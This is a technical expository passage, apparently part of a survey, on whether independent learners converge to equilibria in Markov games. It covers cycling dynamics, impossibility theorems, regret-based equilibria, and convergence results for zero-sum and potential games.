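A player's past experience can mislead it once the others have changed their policies. In the two-state game, always keeping in state 1 is worth 4 to player 1, whatever player 2 does. The value of always sending depends on q, the probability that player 2 sends. It is 9 at q = 0, 6.26 at q = 0.2, 2.48 at q = 0.6 and 0 at q = 1. Suppose player 2 has moved from q = 0.2 to q = 0.6, and player 1 estimates the value of sending by averaging equal amounts of experience from each. The estimate is 4.37, so player 1 sends, although sending is now worth only 2.48 and keeping is worth 4. Player 1 could discard its old experience, but its estimate would then be noisier because it would have less data. Even perfect, up-to-date estimates do not guarantee that the players settle.

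### Circling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, let p and q again be the two players' probabilities of heads, and let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, so both run from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads). Player 1's expected payoff is xy, and player 2's is −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0.

Suppose each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest. With step size η, the updates are

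new x = x + ηy,  new y = y − ηx.

Squaring and adding gives (new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Each step takes the players further from the equilibrium, so they spiral outwards. Starting from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 with η = 0.1, they complete a lap in about 63 steps and are at distance 1 from the equilibrium after 324. After that, x or y sometimes reaches the end of its range, 1 or −1, and stops there. The distance never falls below 1 again, because it is at least 1 whenever x or y is at a limit, and steps that don't hit a limit increase it. Exploitability, which is |x| + |y| in this game, starts at 0.2 and eventually stays at 1 or more.

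The players' average policies are much closer to equilibrium than their current ones. Since x changes by ηy at each step, the sum of the y values is the total change in x divided by η. After 324 steps x has changed by at most about 1.2, so the average y is at most 1.2/(0.1 × 324), or about 0.04. The same calculation bounds the average x by about 0.03. The average policies therefore have exploitability below 0.07, while the current policies have exploitability of at least 1. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it.

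*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) reviews a series of results showing that, in zero-sum games, guarantees about the time average can hold while the policies diverge, cycle or behave chaotically. A good average is therefore no evidence that the last iterate is good. Some modified learning rules do converge in zero-sum games.

In general-sum games, even the players' average play can fail to reach a Nash equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1964 for fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the others' past play. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) extends Shapley's result to the replicator dynamic, which raises an action's probability when the action does better than average. In some games, a cycle attracts nearby play under this dynamic, so the players return to the cycle after a small disturbance.

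Averaging also becomes ambiguous when a game has several states. Averaging two stationary policies state by state does not average their values, because the averaged policy visits the states at different rates.

### What action values leave out

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate Q-values and then derive a policy from them. In the two-state game the equilibrium Q-values are:

| State | Action | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
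|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (player 1 chooses) | keep | 4 | 4 |
| 1 (player 1 chooses) | send | 4 | 6 |
| 2 (player 2 chooses) | keep | 7 | 4 |
| 2 (player 2 chooses) | send | 3 | 4 |

Each player's own two actions are both worth 4, so its own Q-values give it no reason to prefer 2/3 or 5/12 to any other probability. Even the whole table of Q-values doesn't determine the equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this type there is another with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium. Here, we can construct one by raising player 1's reward for sending from 0 to 0.25, and its reward when player 2 keeps from 3 to 3.25. In the new game's only stationary equilibrium, player 2 sends with probability 1/2, and player 1's value in state 2 falls from 16/3 to 5. Every Q-value stays the same because the higher rewards exactly offset the lower future value.

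A method that maps this table to a policy gives the same policy for both games, so it is wrong for at least one. If it returns 2/3 and 5/12 for the altered game, player 1 can gain 0.13 from state 1 by always sending. Zinkevich and colleagues note that storing state values as well as Q-values might avoid the problem. In this game, player 1's value in state 2 is 7(1−q) + 3q, so knowing that value is enough to find q. But an independent learner in player 2's position does not see player 1's values.

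Value iteration, the backward induction that gave a cycle of actions in the two-state game, also fails here. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that, starting from zero, it never converges to the stationary equilibrium's values. They propose accepting the cycle as a solution, called a cyclic equilibrium, in which the players repeat a finite sequence of stationary policies forever and no player can gain by deviating at any stage.

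In the two-state game the cycle has five stages. First only player 2 sends, then both players send, then only player 1 sends, and then both keep for two stages. Once the cycle is under way, the game stays in state 2 for three steps while player 2 keeps, moves to state 1, and returns to state 2 at the next step. Every five steps player 1 earns 9 and player 2 earns 6, or 1.8 and 1.2 per step. Both do better than at the stationary equilibrium, where their long-run averages are about 1.21 and 1.13. To follow the cycle, however, they must agree on which stage they are in, which requires a shared clock and a shared starting point.

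Zinkevich and colleagues also tested value iteration on random games with γ = 0.75. In turn-based games it reached a cycle of at most 100 stages in 99.99% of cases, counting a stationary policy as a cycle of length one. In games with simultaneous moves, one version of value iteration reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. In 26% of the largest of these games, no method tested found a stationary equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán concludes from the theorem about Q-values and from PPAD-hardness that dynamic programming has no counterpart in general-sum games. This is true for stationary policies, but dynamic programming still works if policies can depend on time.

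*Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (2019) reports experiments on a game of the same type, where the equilibrium probability of one action is 2/3. The average Q-values of all six algorithms approached the equilibrium Q-values, but the policies of only two algorithms settled, while those of the other four cycled.

### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

Player 2's equilibrium probability, 5/12, depends on player 1's rewards and not on player 2's own. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, show that this dependence is an obstacle for a whole class of learning rules. They call a rule uncoupled if each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Independent learners are uncoupled, and they usually observe less than this definition allows.

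The theorem concerns learning rules that run in continuous time, are deterministic and smooth, and have no memory beyond the current strategies. A rule succeeds on a family of games, each with exactly one Nash equilibrium, if in every game it reaches the equilibrium from every start and small errors near the equilibrium shrink exponentially. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule succeeds on any family that contains all the games close to a certain example.

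The main idea of the proof also works in the two-state game:

1. Recall that raising player 1's reward for keeping to 1.1 moves the equilibrium to q = 0.374 and leaves p at 2/3. A successful rule must therefore rest at that point in the altered game.
2. Player 2's rewards are the same in both games, so an uncoupled player 2 does not adjust q there in the original game either. Other small changes to player 1's rewards give the same result for every q near 5/12.
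3. So when p = 2/3, player 2 never corrects an error in its own probability. By the same argument, when q = 5/12, player 1 never corrects an error in p.

Near the equilibrium, a smooth rule acts like a matrix that turns the current errors into rates of change. Step 3 implies that the diagonal entries of this matrix are 0, so its eigenvalues add up to 0. But errors shrink exponentially only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which would make the sum negative. To a first approximation, a small disc of starting points around the equilibrium keeps its area and so cannot shrink to a point.

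With two probabilities, the eigenvalues could be purely imaginary. The players would then circle the equilibrium, and smaller effects might still slowly draw them in. Hart and Mas-Colell avoid this case by using a three-player game in which each player has two actions and wins by choosing differently from the next player in the circle. The matrix has three eigenvalues that add up to 0, so unless one of them is 0, at least one has a positive real part and some small errors grow.

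Independent learners can fail to settle because they don't know each other's payoffs. A learning rule that uses every player's payoffs can compute an equilibrium and move straight towards it. Uncoupled rules, which don't use other players' payoffs, still succeed in zero-sum and potential games, where a player's own payoffs reveal enough about the others'. They can also reach correlated equilibria in all finite games. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest that some coordination has to appear either in the equilibrium concept or in the learning rule.

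### A loop of equilibria

Would it help if the players knew the whole game? Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, place no limit on what the players know or compute. They require the following:

- The rule is continuous and deterministic, and it never moves the players away from a Nash equilibrium.
- Some continuous function V of the strategies strictly decreases along every path outside the set of equilibria.
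- V is constant on each connected piece of that set.

They prove that for some games no such rule exists. Their example is a one-shot game with three actions per player. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. Its corners, in order, are top–left, top–right, middle–right, middle–centre, bottom–centre and bottom–left. Along each side, one player keeps its action while the other gradually shifts probability from one action to another. Neither player can gain by deviating at any point on the loop.

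Suppose that a suitable rule exists. The space of all strategy profiles has no holes, so we can stretch a film across the loop inside it. If we run the rule for long enough, the whole film moves into a thin tube around the loop, because V falls everywhere off the loop. The film's rim stays where it is because every equilibrium is at rest, and the film cannot tear because the rule is continuous. The film would therefore still span the loop while staying inside the tube, which is impossible because the tube goes around a hole that the film would have to cross.

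The third requirement is strong enough to rule out some dynamics that always reach an equilibrium. Suppose the players' strategies are points on a disc, the rim consists of equilibria, and every interior point drifts upwards until it reaches the rim. Every path ends at an equilibrium, but the slightest push inwards from the bottom of the rim sends the players across the whole disc. The theorem does not count this as convergence, so it does not show that most starting points fail to lead to an equilibrium.

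The example is also degenerate, since it depends on exact ties that a small change in the payoffs would break. The 2022 version of the paper extends the result to ε-Nash equilibria, for ε up to about 0.09 with payoffs between 0 and 1, and to a set of games with positive volume. This version requires the learning rule to stay fixed at every approximate equilibrium, so it does not cover a rule that keeps improving once its exploitability is small.

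In games without such ties, suitable rules do exist. One of them picks a Nash equilibrium and moves straight towards it from everywhere. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) show that computing even one step of this rule is as hard as finding an equilibrium, because the step points along a line that contains the equilibrium, and they give a polynomial-time method for finding an equilibrium on a given line. They conjecture that if some rule reaches an equilibrium in every game and each of its steps takes polynomial time, then P = PPAD. This does not follow from the PPAD-hardness of finding equilibria, because such a rule might take exponentially many polynomial-time steps. The conjecture is still open, and they give evidence that the usual style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box, will not settle it.

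*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, November 2026) applies the same topology to a weaker goal, the first-order Nash equilibrium, at which no player can raise its payoff to first order by a small change of strategy. Researchers often settle for this when a player's payoff is not concave in its own strategy, as is typical when the strategy is a list of neural network weights.

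The example is a two-player zero-sum game in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoff is a quadratic polynomial. Its first-order equilibria form a six-sided loop and one isolated point. The loop exists because the choices are bounded, so a player at 1 who would gain by going higher stays there. The theorem rules out any continuous deterministic learning rule that does not move from any first-order equilibrium and brings all starting points uniformly close to the set of these equilibria. It covers gradient methods with changing step sizes. It also covers methods with momentum or other finite memory, provided the stored quantities have a fixed value at every equilibrium.

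This obstacle remains when the game changes slightly, so it does not depend on exact ties. It also applies to approximate first-order equilibria if the tolerance is small enough. Soleymani and colleagues list exceptions, including randomised or discontinuous rules and rules that move towards one selected equilibrium. They do not study Markov games.

### Random search gets there slowly

Randomised rules can succeed where smooth deterministic ones fail. In *Regret testing*, Foster and Young (2006) study players who see neither the opponent's payoffs nor its actions. Each player draws a mixed strategy at random and uses it for a long block of rounds, occasionally trying each of its actions. If some action earned noticeably more than the strategy did, the player draws a new strategy at random, and otherwise it keeps the old one. In any finite two-player one-shot game, this rule can bring the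 players as close as desired to an equilibrium in most rounds.

Germano and Lugosi modified regret testing so that the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1. Their 2007 article, *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, covers almost all finite games with any number of players. The players use only their own past payoffs and need not know they have opponents. This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the players jump at random instead of moving smoothly.

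Players who redraw their strategies at random until they land near an equilibrium eventually succeed, but the search can take very long. In matching pennies, the pairs (x, y) with exploitability at most 0.1 make up 1/200 of the square of all pairs, so the players need about 200 draws. Because payoffs of 1 and −1 are noisy, each draw takes a few hundred rounds to test, and the whole search takes on the order of 100,000 rounds. Now suppose a Markov game has ten states with matching pennies in each, and the players redraw their whole policies until exploitability is at most 0.1 in every state. Each draw succeeds with probability 1 in 200¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²³. The players could search each state separately in this game, but in most Markov games the right policy in one state depends on what happens in the others. Milionis and colleagues make the same point about jumping to random profiles, which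 eventually finds an approximate equilibrium but takes exponential time.

### Low regret in one-shot games

A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to reach in a one-shot game. A player's regret after T rounds is how much more the best fixed action, chosen in hindsight, would have earned than the player did. A learning rule is no-regret if the average regret per round tends to 0. One such rule, multiplicative weights, gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its past earnings. With N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, and if players see what every action would have earned, a suitable version has average regret of at most √(ln N/(2T)), which is about 0.011 for ten actions and 10,000 rounds.

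If every player has low average regret, their play over time is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), even if their strategies never stop cycling. Suppose we draw one of the T rounds at random and everyone plays the strategies they used in that round. A player who instead commits to a fixed action gains, on average, its regret for that action divided by T, so no player can gain more than its average regret by doing this.

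### Why the result does not carry over to Markov games

In a Markov game, the fixed alternative is a whole policy. Applying multiplicative weights with each policy as one action is impractical because there are far too many policies. In a one-state game that lasts ten steps, with two players who have two actions each, a policy with memory must specify an action at each of 349,525 possible histories, so each player has 2³⁴⁹⁵²⁵ deterministic policies.

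A player can benefit from remembering earlier moves in an episode (one run of the game from start to finish), even if every player uses a memoryless policy in that episode. The other players' policies change between episodes, and their early moves can reveal which policies they are using in the current one. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) therefore has to withstand deviations that depend on history.

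We could instead run a separate no-regret rule in each state, but low regret in every state does not imply low regret overall. Suppose player 1 can enter a room only if player 2 lets it in, and in the room player 1 earns 1 if the two choose the same side. In half of the episodes, player 2 lets player 1 in and chooses left. In the other half, it keeps player 1 out but would have chosen right. Player 1 always chooses each side with probability 1/2. If every episode counts equally, including those where player 1 is kept out, left and right would each have matched half the time, so player 1 has no regret in the room. But player 1 enters only when player 2 chooses left, so always choosing left would earn it 1/2 per episode instead of 1/4.

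Player 1 could fix this by counting only the episodes in which it enters the room. However, an alternative policy that also acts differently earlier in the game enters the room in other episodes. The correct weights therefore depend on the alternative and change as the other players learn, and a player does not observe them.

Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, prove that no clever rule can avoid the problem efficiently. They ask for a sequence of policy profiles, with players randomising independently within each, that gives every player low average regret. Their results are:

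- Unless PPAD = P, no polynomial-time algorithm produces such a sequence of memoryless policies for every two-player Markov game.
- Unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every PPAD problem, the same holds for three players whose policies may use memory.
- If the rewards and transitions are unknown, an algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of players, however much computing power it has.

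These limits also apply to a central program that controls all the players and, in the first two results, knows the game completely. They do not depend on a particular learning rule.

The proof turns a low-regret sequence into a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. It uses a Markov game in which the players repeat the one-shot game for H steps per episode. If an algorithm outputs T profiles for this Markov game, a deviating player can start with a list of the T policies its opponent might be using. After each of the opponent's moves, the player gives more weight to the policies that made that move likely. Its total prediction error over the episode, measured in the standard logarithmic way, is at most about ln T. If T is a million, ln T is about 14, so in an episode of 1,000 steps the player predicts the opponent's mixed action accurately in most steps and can best-respond to it.

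If regret is low, even this deviation gains almost nothing, so at some step the players must already be close to best-responding to each other. They randomise independently at that step, so their mixed actions are an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. A program can find this equilibrium by testing each candidate pair. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so producing the low-regret sequence must be hard too.

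The argument fails if T is exponential in H, because the player then has too many candidates to tell apart. It also fails if the players share random numbers. V-learning, for example, lets agents learn independently, but afterwards they must draw a common index from their learning history to play a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Assuming PPAD ≠ P, Foster and colleagues' theorem implies that the independent phase alone does not give low regret in general.

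### An uncoupled algorithm with a slow guarantee

In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (September 2026), Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar give a learning rule that works for all general-sum Markov games, but the training it needs grows exponentially with the length of the game. The players do not communicate, share random numbers or see each other's policies. After each episode of H steps, each player learns its own Q-values under the policies just played and adjusts its action probabilities in every state.

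The rule deals with the moving target by learning more slowly at early steps of the episode than at later ones. At step h, the step size is proportional to T^(−(3(H−h)+1)/(3H+1)), where T is the number of episodes. For H = 2 and T = 10,000, this factor is 0.005 at the first step and 0.27 at the second. Because early policies change slowly, the chances of reaching each later state, and therefore the unknown weights, stay almost constant from one episode to the next, which gives the later policies time to adapt. The players also use each episode's Q-values to predict the next episode's, so their regret depends on how much the Q-values change, not on how large they are.

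The profiles played over T episodes then form an approximate CCE, even against deviations with memory. The error is at most a constant times T^(−3/(3H+1)). The exponent is −3/7 for H = 2 and −3/31 for H = 10, which gives these values without the constant:

| Episodes T | H = 2 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.019 | 0.41 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0027 | 0.26 |
| 10⁹ | 0.00014 | 0.13 |
| 10¹² | 0.000007 | 0.069 |

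To bring this factor down to 0.01 takes about 46,000 episodes for H = 2 and about 5 × 10²⁰ for H = 10.

The constant weakens the guarantee much further. For two players with two actions each, and with the best choice of step size, the constant is about 300 for H = 2 and 31,000 for H = 10. Costs are between 0 and 1 per step, so an error bound above H is uninformative. The bound becomes informative after about 120,000 episodes for H = 2, but only after about 10³⁶ for H = 10.

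The rule does better than this in experiments. Yorulmaz and colleagues ran it for 1,000 episodes on four small games, and the CCE error fell in all of them. The error also fell when players saw only their own states, actions and costs. In that version, players keep their policies fixed for blocks of 500 episodes while they estimate the Q-values, and the guarantee requires that they reach every state reasonably often.

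In discounted games, the players can again cut the game off after a fixed number of steps. With a discount factor of γ = 3/4 and a target error of ε = 0.1, they need 16 steps. For a fixed γ, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so the number of episodes is quasipolynomial in 1/ε.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove a lower bound, assuming ETH for PPAD. For any fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a CCE made up of polynomially many independent profiles if the error must shrink like a fixed power of 1/N, where N is the size of the game. They state the assumption in the strict form now known to be false, but their proof uses it only through Rubinstein's theorem, which needs just the weaker form. The bound rules out only polynomial time, so a gap remains between it and the quasipolynomial algorithm, which they describe as an open problem.

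Even when the error is small, the guarantee covers the mixture of all T profiles, not the profile the players hold when training stops. To play the mixture, the players would have to draw the same episode number and use their policies from that episode. The bound no longer applies if each player draws its own number or keeps its final policy.

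## In which games do independent learners provably get close, and at what cost?

Independent learners provably approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum Markov games and in Markov potential games. In a Markov potential game, when one player alone changes policy, a single function shared by all players changes by the same amount as that player's value. The guarantees differ in what the agents must observe, whether one player or all of them end up near equilibrium, and how fast the required training grows as the allowed error ε shrinks.

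### One slow player and one fast player

In matching pennies, two players who take gradient steps of equal size spiral away from equilibrium. Unequal steps help the slower player. Player 1's strategy x and player 2's strategy y run from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), and the players earn xy and −xy respectively. Suppose player 1's step size is 0.001 and player 2's is 0.1. Player 2 quickly moves to whichever side exploits player 1's bias, and player 1 then drifts back towards x = 0. When x passes 0, player 2 reverses direction.

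The players still cycle, but their path is now a very flat ellipse. During a lap, x²/0.001 + y²/0.1 stays almost constant, so while y swings between −1 and 1, x stays within about √(0.001/0.1) = 0.1 of 0. Player 1 shows heads between 45% and 55% of the time, while player 2 swings from always heads to always tails and back.

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that independent players who learn at unequal speeds get close to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum Markov game that stops with at least some fixed probability at each step. Each player sees the states, its own actions and its own rewards, but not the opponent's actions. After each episode, it estimates the gradient of its value by multiplying its total reward by the gradient of the log-probabilities of the actions it took. This estimate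 is correct on average. Each player also takes a random action a small fraction of the time, which limits the noise in the estimate.

Against a fixed opponent, a player faces an MDP, where a policy that no small change can improve is already optimal, as long as play reaches the states that matter. Gradient ascent therefore does not get stuck at a suboptimal policy, even though the player's value is not concave in its own policy, so the fast player stays close to a best response. The slow player improves its policy against an opponent who nearly best-responds, which lowers its own exploitability.

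The guarantee covers only the slow player. If we pick one of that player's policies at random from the whole run, the policy's expected exploitability is at most ε. To get a good policy for the other player, we have to run the procedure again with the roles swapped. The players must also agree in advance who is slow. The number of episodes in the bound grows as 1/ε^12.5, so halving ε multiplies it by about 5,800. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise the bound and expect it can be improved.

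### Two speeds inside each player

The players do not need different roles if each learns at two speeds. In *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), each agent sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and need not know that it has an opponent. For every state, it keeps a quickly changing Q-value for each of its actions and a slowly changing estimate of the state's value. The Q-values reflect the opponent's current play. Because the state values change so slowly, each state resembles a fixed one-shot game while the players adapt to each other. Agents choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ sets how much they randomise.

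If τ falls to 0 and play can reach every state whatever the players do, both players' value estimates converge to the equilibrium values with probability 1, and weighted time averages of their policies converge to an equilibrium. If τ stops at a positive floor, a weaker reachability condition is enough, but an error remains. Sayin and colleagues simulate a game with five states, three actions per player, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.6 and a floor of 0.0002. With these values, their formula gives an upper bound of about 0.05 on what a player could gain by deviating. With γ = 0.99, the same formula gives about 3,500, although no player could gain more than 200.

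The theorem gives no convergence rate, and the conditions for exact convergence make the temperature τ fall very slowly. Under the schedule in the other simulation, τ starts at 0.07 and would take about 10⁹⁸ visits to a state to halve. The value estimates in that simulation approached the equilibrium values anyway, so the temperature had less effect there than the theory allows for.

### When both players' current policies converge

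Time averages are inconvenient when the policies are neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their policies. Several papers therefore study the last iterate instead. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai et al., 2023) gave the first last-iterate convergence rates for players who learn from their own payoffs without coordinating. Its bound for Markov games is slightly more than 1/ε⁹ rounds.

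*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) reduces this bound to 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound covers both players' current policies, from every starting state and at every round. The players learn from one continuing run, and each sees only the states and its own actions and payoffs. Both must know the discount factor, how many actions each player has, and that the game is zero-sum.

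Zhang's algorithm uses three speeds, which explain the exponent:

1. A moving average estimates the value of current play in each state. If each new sample has weight κ, the noise in the average is about √κ, so an error of ε requires κ to be proportional to ε².
2. The policies must change more slowly than the average can follow, so their step size is proportional to ε³.
3. The values that define each state's one-shot game must change more slowly than the policies can follow, so their step size is proportional to ε⁴.

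The values therefore need about 1/ε⁴ updates. The algorithm updates them only after play has visited every state, so that the game at a rarely visited state does not change many times between visits.

All of this requires that, under every pair of stationary policies, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some number L. Raghavan's example fails this condition because the game never leaves its second state. Cai and colleagues also give an algorithm that requires no assumptions about the transitions, but its guarantee is weaker, and they call it path convergence.

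Without its constant and logarithmic factors, Zhang's bound is (A+B)⁴(L+1)/((1−γ)⁹ε⁴) rounds for an error of ε, where A and B are the numbers of actions the two players have. Suppose each player has two actions, L = 10, γ = 0.9 and rewards are between 0 and 1, so a player's total discounted reward is at most 10. The bound is then about 3 × 10¹² rounds for an error of 1, and 16 times as many for an error of 0.5.

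### Markov potential games

A Markov game is a Markov potential game if there is a function Φ such that, for every player i, every state s and all policies,

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

The simplest case is a team whose members all receive the same reward, where Φ is the value they share. In general, the definition means that each player's value equals Φ plus a term that depends only on the other players' policies, so the player's value and Φ have the same gradient with respect to that player's own policy. If all players simultaneously take a gradient step on their own values, together they take one gradient step on Φ. No player needs to know Φ or see the others' actions to do this.

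Large steps could still overshoot. In the one-state matching game, if one player always chooses left and the other always chooses right, and both switch, they still don't match. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, therefore bound how sharply the gradient of Φ can change, and choose a step size small enough that every joint step raises Φ. Since Φ has a maximum, it cannot keep rising by much, so at some point the players take a very small step. By the same MDP property as in the zero-sum case, no player can then gain much by deviating. They prove that at least one of the first T profiles is an ε-Nash equilibrium, where

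T = 16nγD²SAΦ_max / ((1−γ)⁵ε²).

Here n is the number of players, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions and Φ_max the largest value of the potential. D measures how hard some states are to reach, and is 1 if there is only one state. In the matching game with γ = 3/4, T is about 197,000/ε², or about 20 million updates for ε = 0.1 and 79 million for ε = 0.05.

The players in this game need far fewer updates. If both start by choosing left with probability 0.6 and use the theorem's step size, 1/384, each update increases their distance from 50–50 by about 1%, and both always choose left after 156 updates. The theorem doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium, though. If one player starts at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, they move to 50–50, which is an equilibrium worth half as much.

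These updates use exact gradients. When players estimate the gradients from play, the bound from Leonardos and colleagues is about 1/ε⁶ updates. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) removes the explicit dependence on the number of states from the exact-gradient bound. An ordinary gradient scales the update in each state by how often play visits it, so players learn slowly in rarely visited states. Their rule leaves out this factor. When players estimate values from samples using linear functions, the bound is about 1/ε⁵ samples. Ding and colleagues also prove that another rule converges both in zero-sum games and in games where all players share one reward, even if the players do not know which kind of game they are in.

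### How demanding the potential condition is

A game can fail the definition even when its players rank all outcomes the same way. Suppose two firms each choose *stay* or *leave* at every step. While the market is open, firm 1 earns a reward of 2 per step and firm 2 earns 1. If either firm leaves, the market closes for good after that step. With γ = 3/4, the firms' values are 8 and 4 if both always stay, and 2 and 1 if either leaves at the first step.

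Start with both firms leaving, and let them switch one at a time:

| Switch | Change in that firm's value |
|---|---|
| Firm 1 starts to stay | 0 |
| Firm 2 starts to stay | +3 |
| Firm 1 goes back to leaving | −6 |
| Firm 2 goes back to leaving | 0 |

The firms are back where they started, so any potential must also return to its starting value. But the potential would have to change by the sum of these amounts, −3, so this game has no potential. Halving firm 1's rewards would make it a potential game. Leonardos and colleagues call a game that can be rescaled this way a weighted Markov potential game and show that their convergence result still holds for such games.

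Rescaling the players' gains does not make the two-state game a Markov potential game. Measured from state 1, the gains around its cycle of switches are 5, 0.86, 4 and 0. Three are positive and none is negative, so their weighted sum is above 0 for any positive weights on the players. The game also has no equilibrium in deterministic policies, while every Markov potential game has one.

A potential game in each state does not guarantee a Markov potential game either. Leonardos and colleagues describe a game in which one player always receives 2 in the first state and the other always receives 2 in the second. These rewards do not depend on actions, so each state is trivially a potential game. But the game changes state exactly when the players' actions differ, so either player can reverse the other's choice of next state, and they are in effect playing matching pennies. The guarantee does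 hold if the players' actions cannot affect transitions.

### Approximate potentials and partial observation

If firm 1 earned 1.1 per step instead of 2, the market game would be nearly a potential game. If the firms stay with probabilities p and q, the function 1.05/(1 − γpq) matches every change in either firm's value to within 0.15. A game with a function that matches these changes to within α is called a Markov α-potential game.

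Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, bounds how much the players could gain by deviating, averaged over T rounds of training. One part of the bound shrinks as T^(−1/4) if players keep their policies fixed while they collect samples, and as T^(−2/15) if they update after every step of one continuing run. Halving that part takes 16 times as much training in the first setting and about 180 times as much in the second. Other parts never shrink, and they grow with α, with any fixed bias in the players' estimates, and with how strongly one player's action affects the transitions. If the potential is the discounted value of some shared reward, α enters the bound only as a single added term. Otherwise the analysis multiplies α by other factors.

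Such a floor applies to the guarantee, and players may still get closer to equilibrium. For example, the firms in the market game can reach an exact equilibrium at any α, because rescaling turns their game into a potential game.

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies players who see only noisy signals of their own part of the state. Each player's part changes only through that player's actions, and the players affect each other only through rewards. A player's best policy may depend on everything that player has observed. The paper assumes that the influence of old information fades, so that each time two different beliefs about the state are updated on the same new signal, the distance between them shrinks to at most 1−ρ times its previous value. With ρ = 0.2, at most about 1% of the initial distance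 is left after 20 steps.

Each player can therefore treat a window of its last m observations and actions as the state. This makes the game approximately a potential game, in which independent learners reach an ε-Nash equilibrium. The complexity does not grow exponentially with the number of players, but it is quasipolynomial because m grows with log(1/ε) and the number of possible windows grows exponentially with m. With two possible observations and two actions, for example, there are about 5 × 10¹¹ possible windows of 20 observations and the 19 actions between them.

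### When gradient steps move away from equilibrium

Without a potential or a zero-sum structure, independent gradient steps can fail to converge to an equilibrium even if they start close to one. In a linear-quadratic game, the state and actions are lists of real numbers, the next state is a linear function of both, and each player's cost is quadratic. Gradient steps find the optimal policy when there is one player, but Etesami reports that Mazumdar and colleagues constructed general-sum linear-quadratic games in 2020 in which policy gradient need not converge to an equilibrium even locally.

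A simpler quadratic game without states shows how this can happen. Three players each choose a number, and each tries to minimise the squared distance between its own number and −3 times the next player's number. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose 0, and each player's best response is unique. Suppose the players start at 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Their best responses are then 0, 0.3 and −0.3. If they all take small gradient steps towards these best responses, the numbers spiral outwards. In a potential game the players could not circle like this, because each small joint step would raise Φ.

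Etesami cites a result of Hambly and colleagues that natural policy gradient, a variant of policy gradient, reaches an equilibrium in finite-horizon linear-quadratic games if the system has enough noise.

### V-learning reaches a weaker target

V-learning, an algorithm by Chi Jin and colleagues, works in all general-sum games with a fixed number of steps, but it is designed to find a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). For each state and step, each agent stores one value and uses a no-regret rule to choose among its own actions. It needs no table of joint actions, which for ten players with two actions each would have 1,024 entries per state.

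Yorulmaz and colleagues point out that the agents learn separately but need a shared random index to play the resulting policy. In zero-sum games, a related algorithm, Nash V-learning, gives each player an approximate Nash policy. Daskalakis and colleagues note that it needs much less data than their own method, but that its policies depend on the history of play.

In general-sum games a CCE can include play that no Nash equilibrium allows. Take a symmetric one-shot game in which each player's payoffs are:

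| Own action | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A's payoff is always 0.5 higher than C's, so neither player uses C in a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose a shared random draw tells both players to choose A, both to choose B or both to choose C, with probability 1/3 each. Each player gets 5/6 on average. A player who ignored the draw would get 2/3 by always choosing A, 1/3 by always choosing B and 1/6 by always choosing C. Neither player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the draw, so this is a CCE, although both players choose C a third of the time. A player who could see the draw before deciding whether to follow it would switch from C to A.

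### Why a finite budget leaves an error

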